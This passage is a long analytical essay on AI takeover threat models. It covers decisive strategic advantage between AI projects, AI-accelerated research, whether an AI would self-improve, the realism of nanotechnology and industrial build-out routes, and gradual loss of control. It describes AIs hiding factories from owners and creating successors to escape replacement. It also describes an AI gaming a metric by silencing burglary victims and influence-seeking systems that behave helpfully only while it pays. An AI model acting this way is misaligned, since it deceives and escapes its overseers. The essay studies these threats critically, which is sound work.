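The table also assumes that the follower stays exactly three months behind while everything speeds up. Critics of Bostrom's picture doubt that any project could keep ahead like this. Christiano expects change to be gradual, with rivals close behind the leader. In 2014 he pointed out that an AI project could multiply its output a thousandfold and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. The main exception he allowed was that if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and that clear communication could make it even less likely, because the change would have to take people by surprise.

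In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) granted Christiano's view of the future, which he had heard Christiano describe as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that one project might dominate anyway, and put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

A chess player with an Elo rating 400 points above another's wins about nine times in ten. Kokotajlo imagined rating countries at war in the same way, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes from any given year would have easily beaten those from thirty years earlier. Small countries with advanced technology had repeatedly beaten large empires. He concluded that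 a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should then be enough, or about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo, who admits that he is no historian, imagines sending Germany back to 1910 with its aircraft, tanks and trained crews. The comparison is weaker for an AI project, because one that was thirty years ahead in ideas would still have to build everything.

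One project could get far ahead of each rival without outpacing the rest of the world combined. Suppose there are 1,000 publicly known ideas, and each project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. The leader has 100 secret ideas, and each of nine rivals has 50 of its own. Together, the rivals make discoveries more than eight times as fast as the leader. But each rival can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead of each of them.

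Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it abroad. Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project leaks much less than a whole economy, and that spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

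Rivals could also cooperate. If the nine projects in the example pooled their secrets, each could use 1,450 ideas and they would overtake the leader. Kokotajlo replied that pooling AI research is difficult because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would itself count as a project. With the second reply, he keeps his conclusion that some project might dominate but gives up the idea that it would be the original leader.

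His numbers are also less favourable than he suggests. In his sketch, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the thirty years he thought necessary. A three-month lead would be worth 2.5 to 25 years, all of it below thirty.

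### Two cars and a tailwind

While writing a reply to his critics, Kokotajlo realised that his argument contained a different and more serious mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

He compares competing projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Likewise, if projects keep all their discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

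Real projects take most of their ideas from elsewhere. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals can use those ideas too. As progress accelerates, the leader then moves slightly further ahead, but the time its rivals need to reach its current level shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

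The same objection applies to Cotra's argument. An example is two companies that are three months apart today, with a doubling time that then becomes ten times shorter.

| Where the extra speed comes from | The leader's lead in time | The leader's advantage in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own secret discoveries | 3 months | about 320 times |
| A mixture, with the lead shrinking to a third | 1 month | about 7 times |
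| Discoveries that both companies share | 9 days | 1.8 times |

The present gap is therefore compatible with almost any outcome, depending on how much of the acceleration the leader can keep to itself. Cotra reasonably expects that it could keep a lot, because the extra researchers would be the company's own AI models, which it need not let anyone else use. Among other remedies, she proposes a law requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the same AI researchers, which by the table's logic would move the result towards the bottom row.

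A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and he answered that it might. Both kinds of lead seem to matter, because the gap in ability affects who would win a fight and the gap in time determines how long the leader has to use its advantage before someone else catches up. A nine-day lead would be long enough to run a great many computations but too short to build a factory.

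Kokotajlo still defends part of the argument. He thinks that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. In his view, a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain a decisive advantage. He also expects such an advantage to be more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as the technology.

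Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller entities such as companies could. Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined AIs gaining control of the company that built or bought them, and the company then gaining control of the US government from within rather than fighting the United States. On that view, an AI might need only a modest lead of its own if it could use a state's power.

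### How close the competitors are

Many rivals may also reach the crucial point at nearly the same time. In Turchin and Denkenberger's example of 1,000 teams succeeding at random moments during a year, the first two finish only hours apart. Even if time horizons doubled ten times as fast as they do now, an eight-hour lead would make the leader's time horizon only about 2% longer. But the gap depends heavily on the number of teams. With *n* teams, the average gap between the first two is 1/(*n* + 1) of a year. Five teams would give a gap of two months, which at the faster pace would make the leader's time horizon about 47 times as long. Five is more realistic, since only a few companies are near the front, though real companies do not finish at random. They watch and copy one another, which tends to bring them closer together, and rival states might sabotage a project that seemed about to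 win.

The gap between the companies may be larger than it appears from their public models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to more powerful models that companies use internally and release later or not at all, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how large the gap is. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

There is also evidence that companies hoard ideas, as Kokotajlo's model requires. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the company, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have little reason to remove such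 information if its rivals already knew everything useful. Still, Cotra observes that the leaders have stayed within months of one another, which suggests that secrecy has not yet given any of them a commanding lead.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

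A doubling of speed is still far short of a tenfold increase, and it raises the value of a three-month lead from 1.8 to 3.2 in the first table above. Reaching the larger numbers would require a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the second. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views of how much computing power limits research, but a shortage could still slow research later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which adding AI researchers would not make possible on its own. Davidson now expects AI to take over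 AI research sooner than he did before, but he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

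A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the success rate rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with the agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

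These results are impressive, but a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of only a few hours, far below the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger difference at a stricter standard of 80% success. Time horizons estimated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data supported for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's data supported. For the most advanced models in September, he compared a test-based estimate of 26.7 hours with one of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. He attributes part of the difference to test designers choosing tasks with more clear-cut answers than real work has.

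Naam could make little use of data from Anthropic, which has published less, and some of his critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. If they are right, the race is less close than it looks. But Naam's figures don't contradict METR's finding. An agent that fails half the time can still save researchers a lot of work if they can run many copies and easily discard the failures. This depends on people who can recognise a failure, so it speeds up the company without giving the AI much ability to advance on its own.

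AI models still seem to have weak judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason, the article says, is that training by trial and error works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

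A project could dispense with human researchers only if its AI could judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The weakness is therefore some evidence that no public model could improve itself rapidly without people in late 2026. It is poor evidence about how long that will last, because OpenAI's success rate on its shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

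An AI that could improve itself might choose not to, contrary to what the usual case for fearing AI assumes. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) accepts that a more capable AI is dangerous to anyone whose goals it does not share, but argues that this gives an AI the same reason to fear creating a more capable successor.

Training the successor on exactly the same objective may not avoid this danger, as an example from Salib shows. An AI rewarded for making paperclips learns to value bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. It trains a better successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal it could have bent. The first AI could not easily copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is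 spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

Exact copies would avoid the retraining, but if each copy wanted to be the one bending metal, the copies would compete with each other. Faster computers would be a safer improvement. But Salib points out that getting them could require a long series of actions in the physical world, which people might notice and stop.

Whether an AI improves itself then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of doing so, improving itself, and keeping a successor loyal to its goals. Salib expects them to come in that order, because almost anyone can understand why a smarter machine might be dangerous, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. If alignment were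 easier than self-improvement, an AI could safely improve itself as soon as it was able to, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

This argument exposes a gap in the claim that every capable agent would seek more intelligence. But an AI may have reason to create a successor without being certain that the successor will keep its goals. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 20% of what it wants if it stays as it is, perhaps because its developers will soon replace it. A successor would achieve 90% if it kept the AI's goals and nothing if it did not. The AI does better to create the successor if the chance of it keeping those goals is above 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Salib mentions that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models, which makes creating a successor more attractive.

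Salib acknowledges that people can also improve AI themselves. In 2024 he noted that GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not very good at AI research. Later models are much better at it, and they help build their successors because companies tell them to. No plateau has appeared. This does little to refute Salib, since present agents do not seem to have lasting goals that a successor could work against, but his argument offers little reassurance while people are still directing the research.

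He also considers whether several AIs could agree to stop. A few AIs that could inspect one another's code might reach such an agreement more easily than governments do, and they might then prevent people from building anything more capable. An AI that stopped improving itself would lose its lead as its rivals caught up, unless it also stopped everyone else, which would already require considerable power over other people's research.

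## Whether the technologies assumed in takeover scenarios are realistic

An AI starts out as software on computers that people own, power and repair, however far ahead of its rivals it is. To overcome everyone who opposes it, it needs a way to act in the physical world. If it intends to do without people afterwards, it also needs a way to keep power stations and chip factories running. The classic takeover scenarios meet these needs with technology that does not exist yet, and critics doubt that even a superintelligence could develop it quickly.

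### Why nanotechnology became the standard example

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule, using molecule-sized machines. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out many technical details in his 1991 doctoral thesis. His followers hoped to build a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes this as a machine, perhaps small enough to sit on a desktop, that could make many kinds of large products with atomic precision.

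One of those products would be another nanofactory. If every nanofactory made one copy of itself a day, a single one would become more than a million in 20 days (2^20 = 1,048,576).

Mohseni's model of trade implied that an AI has reason to provide for human technicians as long as it needs them. Factories that copied themselves would be very convenient for a takeover story, because the AI would need people only until the first factory worked. A reader commenting on titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that a superintelligence with this technology "does not wait for you to buy things from it" and would simply make whatever it wanted.

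Yudkowsky calls the example a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. In 2021 he began calling the imagined machines "diamondoid bacteria", after a family of rigid molecules with a diamond-like structure. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, searched for the phrase and found no scientific paper that used it. The critic Émile Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk, while Carlsmith used it as an example of a future technology that feels unreal but may still arrive.

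### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known scientific criticism of Drexler. Writing in *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two problems. The first, which he called "fat fingers", is that a machine controlling a chemical reaction has to control the surrounding atoms as well as the one it is adding. It therefore needs several "fingers", but these are also made of atoms, and there is no room for them all. The second, "sticky fingers", is that an atom may bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

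Drexler replied in open letters in 2003 that his machines neither had nor needed such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, much as the machinery of living cells does. Smalley responded that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Grey goo is unlikely*, he wrote that precise control requires "something very much like an enzyme", a protein that holds molecules in place and helps them react. Enzymes work in water, and Smalley thought this severely limited what such a machine could make. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would work without any liquid. Smalley thought Drexler was imagining a world in which atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

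By mentioning enzymes, Smalley conceded, perhaps unintentionally, that molecular machines can do at least some precise chemistry. But Drexler was defending a much more general factory. He had calculations for it but no working part, and only experiments could take the argument further.

### What researchers managed to build

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration from the early 2000s. The group planned to place atoms by mechanical force, then assemble complex structures, then make them in huge numbers, and finally build a nanofactory. It expected to complete the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

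titotal went through the group's publications, and all of them appeared to be theoretical or computational. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of atoms on a surface. The best version failed four times out of five because the atoms tended to come away with the tool, which is close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

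Only one experimental team took part. It was led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had joined after criticising the idea in a debate with one of its supporters. His team abandoned the intended experiments after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the surface in question, so the experimenters could not have told whether they had succeeded. They moved to an easier material and built a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing a single pair of atoms as planned.

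Other kinds of nanotechnology have done better. In 1990, researchers at IBM arranged single atoms to spell the company's initials. Chemists have built molecular "cars" that reach 300 nanometres an hour, which is fast enough to cross a finger in about eight years. Another team used folded DNA to make a device that attacked tumours in mice. None of these can build a copy of itself.

titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it was possible at all. That is an informed guess about a neglected field. The group never had the money it wanted, and ten months of work by one team is weak evidence of what thousands of capable researchers could do. A reader of the post knew of two or perhaps three companies still pursuing the goal.

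Nobody had achieved molecular nanotechnology by 2026. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, still groups it with near-light-speed spacecraft and Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that enclose a star to collect its energy. It quotes Cotra, who expects that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop such things within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs would rapidly become that capable, but objects that hardly anybody has worked out how hard the technologies themselves are to build.

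### Experiments, parts and waiting

Much of the delay in developing a new technology is unrelated to how fast anyone thinks. A program learning Go can play 100,000 games a minute, as titotal points out, but a chemist has to order parts, wait for them, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Even accurate simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

The programmer George Hotz makes the same complaint from his experience in manufacturing. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he says he once believed in a sudden takeoff and changed his mind when he began making a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, or a component fails after 20 minutes. Shipping from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make no matter who designed it.

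A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a project needs *T* years of human thought and *N* rounds of experiment, each lasting *t* years and each depending on the one before. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people, the project takes

*T*/*s* + *N* × *t*

If a project requires four years of thought and eight three-month rounds that faster thinking can't shorten, people need six years to finish it. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast needs two years and about a day and a half. That is about a third of the time, and further increases in speed make almost no difference.

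The AI can finish much sooner only by reducing the number of rounds or the length of each. If it learned enough from each experiment to need two rounds instead of eight, it would finish in six months. People who expect rapid progress are in effect assuming that few rounds would be needed, because a superintelligence would learn far more from every result and might find the answer in existing data. Sceptics think that unfamiliar technology keeps producing surprises that nobody could have deduced. The history of the nanofactory supports the sceptics, since years of calculation did not prepare the theorists for the problem that stopped the experiment. It is unclear how many of those surprises a much better theorist would have foreseen.

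Running experiments in parallel would also help, but it requires more laboratories. Bob McGrew, former head of research at OpenAI, thinks a lack of physical resources for experiments limits discovery more than any shortage of scientists, according to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a podcast interview. An AI that could design a Dyson sphere would still need existing construction machinery to build the factories that make more machinery.

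In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander sets a demanding standard for superintelligence. The AI must be able to advance technology by a century in one year if it has independent control of resources such as laboratories and factories. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but a takeover scenario that uses it can accidentally assume the AI already has those resources. An AI plotting against humanity has to obtain them first, and people may notice.

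A powerful AI might not need robots at first. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the EA Forum, predicts that AI will direct human manual workers before fully automatic factories or nanotechnology appear, because this requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. Good instructions could make ordinary workers as productive as today's best. But an AI that relied on these workers would depend on people who could stop work.

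### The logistics of *AI 2027*

Critics often make this kind of objection to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) objects that extinction scenarios often contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh does not dispute the two claims that most arguments for such scenarios focus on establishing, which are that machines could surpass the best humans and that they might have bad goals. Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, has always assumed that machines of such ability were possible.

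Kaveh thinks people who write takeover scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough hacker can break into. Moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. A coordinated worldwide attack would require preparations so large that somebody would detect them, and it would depend on events that nobody can predict.

How serious the transport problem is depends largely on how fast an automated industry could grow. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings.

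| Time for industry to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 23 years (an economy growing 3% a year) | about 230 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 weeks | 30 weeks |

Fitting that growth into two years would require a doubling about every ten weeks, which is not obviously impossible. Epoch AI describes a study by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it in weeks. However, this result assumes that the robot labour is already available. Fruit flies show that physical things can double in days, but they find their food ready to eat, whereas a factory needs thousands of different inputs and can expand only as fast as the slowest of them.

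The objection that nobody could prepare in secret is weaker against this scenario, because Consensus-1 and the systems before it build most of their industry openly. Governments set aside land for it because they trust the systems and want the benefits. Kaveh's objection about detection is stronger against an AI that has to hide a factory from its owners. In both cases, the AI is still limited by how quickly anyone can mine, ship and assemble things.

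Kaveh's conclusion is also stronger than these arguments support. If the build-out took 20 years instead of three, extinction would not follow by 2030, but that alone would hardly justify the conclusion's "probably ever".

### Systems that resist prediction

Some events are hard to foresee even for someone who knows the relevant laws perfectly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow into large ones. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would then extend the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring them a million times more accurately would extend it by about 40 days. In *The Structure of Opacity*, rfarell (2025) similarly argues that a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding patterns and designing experiments but still could not answer every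 question we might ask it.

An agent can often manage without a long-range forecast. Pilots fly through turbulent air without predicting each gust, because they correct their course as they go. A superintelligence could likewise adjust its plans every few seconds, or choose plans that work in most kinds of weather.

An AI that reveals its hostility and fails may not get another chance, so its untested technology would have to work the first time, against opponents it had never fought. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, calls the assumption of one-sided advantage a common fallacy in fantasies about future war. In these, the new weapon works flawlessly, and the enemy behaves as expected and never thinks of a simple countermeasure. Gubrud was writing about Pentagon planners, but takeover scenarios often have the same flaw. A careful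 AI would know this and might wait until it could test more, which would give people more time to notice.

### Living cells and sinking ships

Defenders of the classic scenarios can point to bacteria as an obvious counterexample to the claim that self-copying molecular machines are impossible. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes bacteria as tiny machines that take apart the material around them and rebuild it into copies of themselves. They spread across the Earth billions of years before people existed.

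Bacteria refute the strongest form of the objection. One of titotal's readers adds that evolution and human engineers have each produced things the other never did, such as living cells and jet engines, so a designer who combined the two approaches might go well beyond both. titotal considers DNA-based devices the most promising branch of the field for much the same reason.

But the existence of cells is poor evidence about how long it would take to design something better. Evolution took billions of years and an immense number of trials to produce them. Bacteria are also larger and more fragile than the machines in the scenarios, and they work in water, like Smalley's enzymes. They show that one kind of molecular machinery is possible, but Drexler's rigid factories would be a different kind.

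Another reply is that nanotechnology was only an illustration. People kept asking how an AI without a body could defeat humanity, and Yudkowsky gave them one answer among many. On this view, if that method would not work, a superintelligence would use another. Several readers therefore told titotal that the article missed the point, although titotal had claimed only to examine one proposed method.

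The readers argued about this using a story in which Alice repeatedly says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar and sink anyway. One reader thought everybody should now trust Alice a little less. Another replied that her real theory was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do.

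Both can be right, depending on how much the example contributed to the overall probability. Suppose there are ten possible ways to sink the ship, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Ruling out one of them lowers it only to 87%. Now suppose the boilers had an 80% chance and the other nine ways 5% each. The total is then 87%, but ruling out the boilers lowers it to 37%.

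For years, supporters of the nanotechnology example presented it as the most thoroughly analyzed method, which makes it more like the boilers in the second case. If it failed because experiments are slow and matter is hard to manipulate, most of the alternatives would face the same difficulties. So the critique should lower one's confidence somewhat, though titotal did not show, or claim to show, that the technology is impossible.

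### The move nobody can foresee

The most ambitious reply is that nobody needs to name a method. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be certain of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, people's failure to see how a superintelligence would win is no evidence that it would not.

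The last step is correct in that a defender who can answer every attack he thinks of has not shown that he is safe from a cleverer opponent. But people are confident in the grandmaster because thousands of games have shown how skill affects results, both players start with equal forces, and both know all the rules. Without equal forces, the grandmaster is no longer certain to win. Even the best player in the world cannot win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

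An AI that depends on its opponents for electricity may or may not be in a position more like that of the lone king. Kaveh rejects the comparison with chess because the board has none of the friction and shortages of the physical world. A good reply is that the real world also contains moves the weaker side doesn't know exist, whereas a chess beginner can see all the pieces. Compared with chess, the real world makes surprise more likely but plans harder to carry out, and the analogy doesn't show which effect is larger.

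Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks whether every domain permits moves that people cannot understand. Superhuman chess programs still play chess, and experts can follow their games afterwards. Manheim leaves open whether greater ability in other domains might lead to actions that people could never make sense of.

An argument that names no method is also very hard to check. Whenever a critic shows that one technology is unrealistic, a defender can say that the AI would use another, so no finding about a particular technology can count against the claim. The claim may still be true, but its probability has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how often greater intelligence has overcome material disadvantages.

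Epoch AI proposes a way to gather some evidence on whether these technologies are realistic. Researchers would define one technology exactly, state their assumptions about the AIs (how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they control), and estimate how long development would take. They would not have to model a superintelligence. If they found that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could too. If the billion experts would probably fail, the remaining disagreement would be about which additional abilities could let AIs succeed.

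Success by the experts would be stronger evidence than failure, since a superior mind might manage what they could not. But the exercise would make part of the dispute a question of engineering rather than imagination. Very few people have tried it, and Epoch AI could name only Binder's study as a public example.

### Technology that people can already foresee

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale accepts that a superintelligence might eventually use a technology nobody has imagined, but expects the first usable advantage to come from one people already know about.

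Pimpale gives two reasons to expect an AI seeking dominance to use known technologies, meaning those that people would expect to develop anyway within 20 to 50 years. They are probably easier to develop, so an AI should reach them first. An actor that wants to dominate also has reason to take the first opportunity that looks good enough, because its competitors may catch up while it waits for a better one. If AI made progress ten times as fast, those 20 to 50 years would shrink to between two and five. At the hundredfold pace in Alexander's definition, they would become about two and a half to six months, provided the AI had the factories.

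Past inventions give this view some support. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, because he understood from the physics of the time how much energy radioactive matter contains. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI, which cites Tsiolkovsky, concedes that it chose successful predictions. Nobody has counted the equally confident predictions that failed. Wells's readers could hardly have known which of his many imagined inventions to worry about.

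There is also a physical argument for Pimpale's view. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a question posted on the EA Forum, suggests that even a superintelligence would be unlikely to overturn the known laws of physics. Machines that make the best use of those laws might therefore look familiar to us, much as the Wright brothers could have made sense of a modern airliner.

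Pimpale's first reason holds only if what is easy for people is also easy for an AI. An AI with superhuman theoretical ability but no laboratory might discover a strange method that needs little equipment before it could build a familiar one that needs a lot. His second reason depends on competition, since an AI with no close rival could wait. Even so, his view is more useful than either extreme, because it gives governments a finite list of things to study.

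### Results that needed no laboratory

AI made remarkable scientific progress in 2026, mostly in fields that don't require physical work. In October, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, for less than three dollars each on average. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Some of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

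In the same month, an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Computer scientists had relied on this assumption for many results. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the proof came in a form a computer could check, and researchers posted simpler versions within days.

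In this real case, an AI found a move that most experts did not expect, which should make people slower to declare that something is impossible for a machine. The case also fits the more hopeful of Manheim's two possibilities, since experts understood the move soon after they saw it.

These achievements show that AI can sharply reduce the time spent on thought in the earlier formula, but they are much weaker evidence about the number of experiments or how long each one takes. A computer can check a proof without waiting for physical materials, but a calculation about a new material is only as accurate as its approximations, and someone eventually has to make the material. Better theory could reduce the number of failed attempts, and faster algorithms might improve the simulations that titotal found so slow, but neither result measured how large these effects would be.

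Hardware design is a useful comparison because it has been tested with the same generation of models. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, Keil (2026), who writes for a venture capital firm's newsletter, used GPT-6 Astra and two competing models to help build an interactive desk lamp. The models could draw parts, design circuit boards and find components to buy, but Keil judged that they were not quite ready for serious hardware engineering on their own. He expects superhuman designers soon, perhaps very soon, but he also expects them to face the same problems as human engineers, such as parts that match their drawings but don't fit together. Distance from suppliers can also cause delays, as in 2006, when SpaceX had to postpone an engine test on a Pacific island because the nearest shop with the right capacitor was about 6,000 miles away.

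## Whether reliance on AI could give it control without new weapons

An AI that already ran people's factories, offices and armed forces would not need to build its own. Some writers therefore think the most likely danger is that people will hand over control gradually, because each step makes somebody richer or safer, and that those who argue about nanotechnology and secret factories are overlooking this. Sceptics answer that armies change far too slowly for this to happen, and that most military equipment needs a crew.

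### Losing control little by little

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described the stereotypical AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought failure would probably look different.

In the first part, the problem is that training by trial and error needs a score, and some things are much easier to score than others. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the official figure is 600. Preventing 200 burglaries would lower it to 480. Persuading a third of the reporting victims to keep quiet would lower it to 400, although every burglary would still happen. An AI trained on the official figure would learn to keep victims quiet. Christiano expected the same trouble wherever people care about something they can't easily measure, such as whether a company creates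 real value or whether voters understand an issue. People would patch the obvious failures, but they would judge the patches by further measurements. Eventually nobody would understand the whole arrangement well enough to steer it, an outcome he called "going out with a whimper".

The second part is about systems that try to expand their influence. Training tests a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would have good reason to score well, since people make more use of systems that do, so training might keep it. It would be helpful for as long as being helpful gained it influence. Society might come to depend on so many of these systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. A war or natural disaster could set off such a failure by creating unfamiliar conditions in which a few systems misbehaved, making conditions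 even less familiar for the rest.

No AI in either part has to invent a weapon or get ahead of all its rivals. Force still matters, because people who realised what had happened could try to take back control. They would fail only if machines did most of the policing and fighting by then, or if people could no longer manage without the machines.

Christiano's warning in November 2026 that a takeover could come within three years has a similar basis. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's reports of misbehaving agents are good evidence that this happens, but much weaker evidence for the three-year timeline, which also depends on how quickly people give such systems real authority.

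### Defending against AI with AI

People might have little choice about relying on AI. Cotra compares them with police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Because AI can find weaknesses in software, developers need AI to find and repair them first. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is subtler and more frequent than before. By the same reasoning, every country's military would end up wholly dependent on AI to protect it from other countries' AI.

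Computer security already shows some of this pressure. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its agent breaks something by mistake, but a hospital could lose a great deal. If attacks increase, defenders will be tempted to give their own agents more freedom. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). For the moment, organisations can protect themselves fairly well by taking the usual precautions promptly, without handing their security over to an AI.

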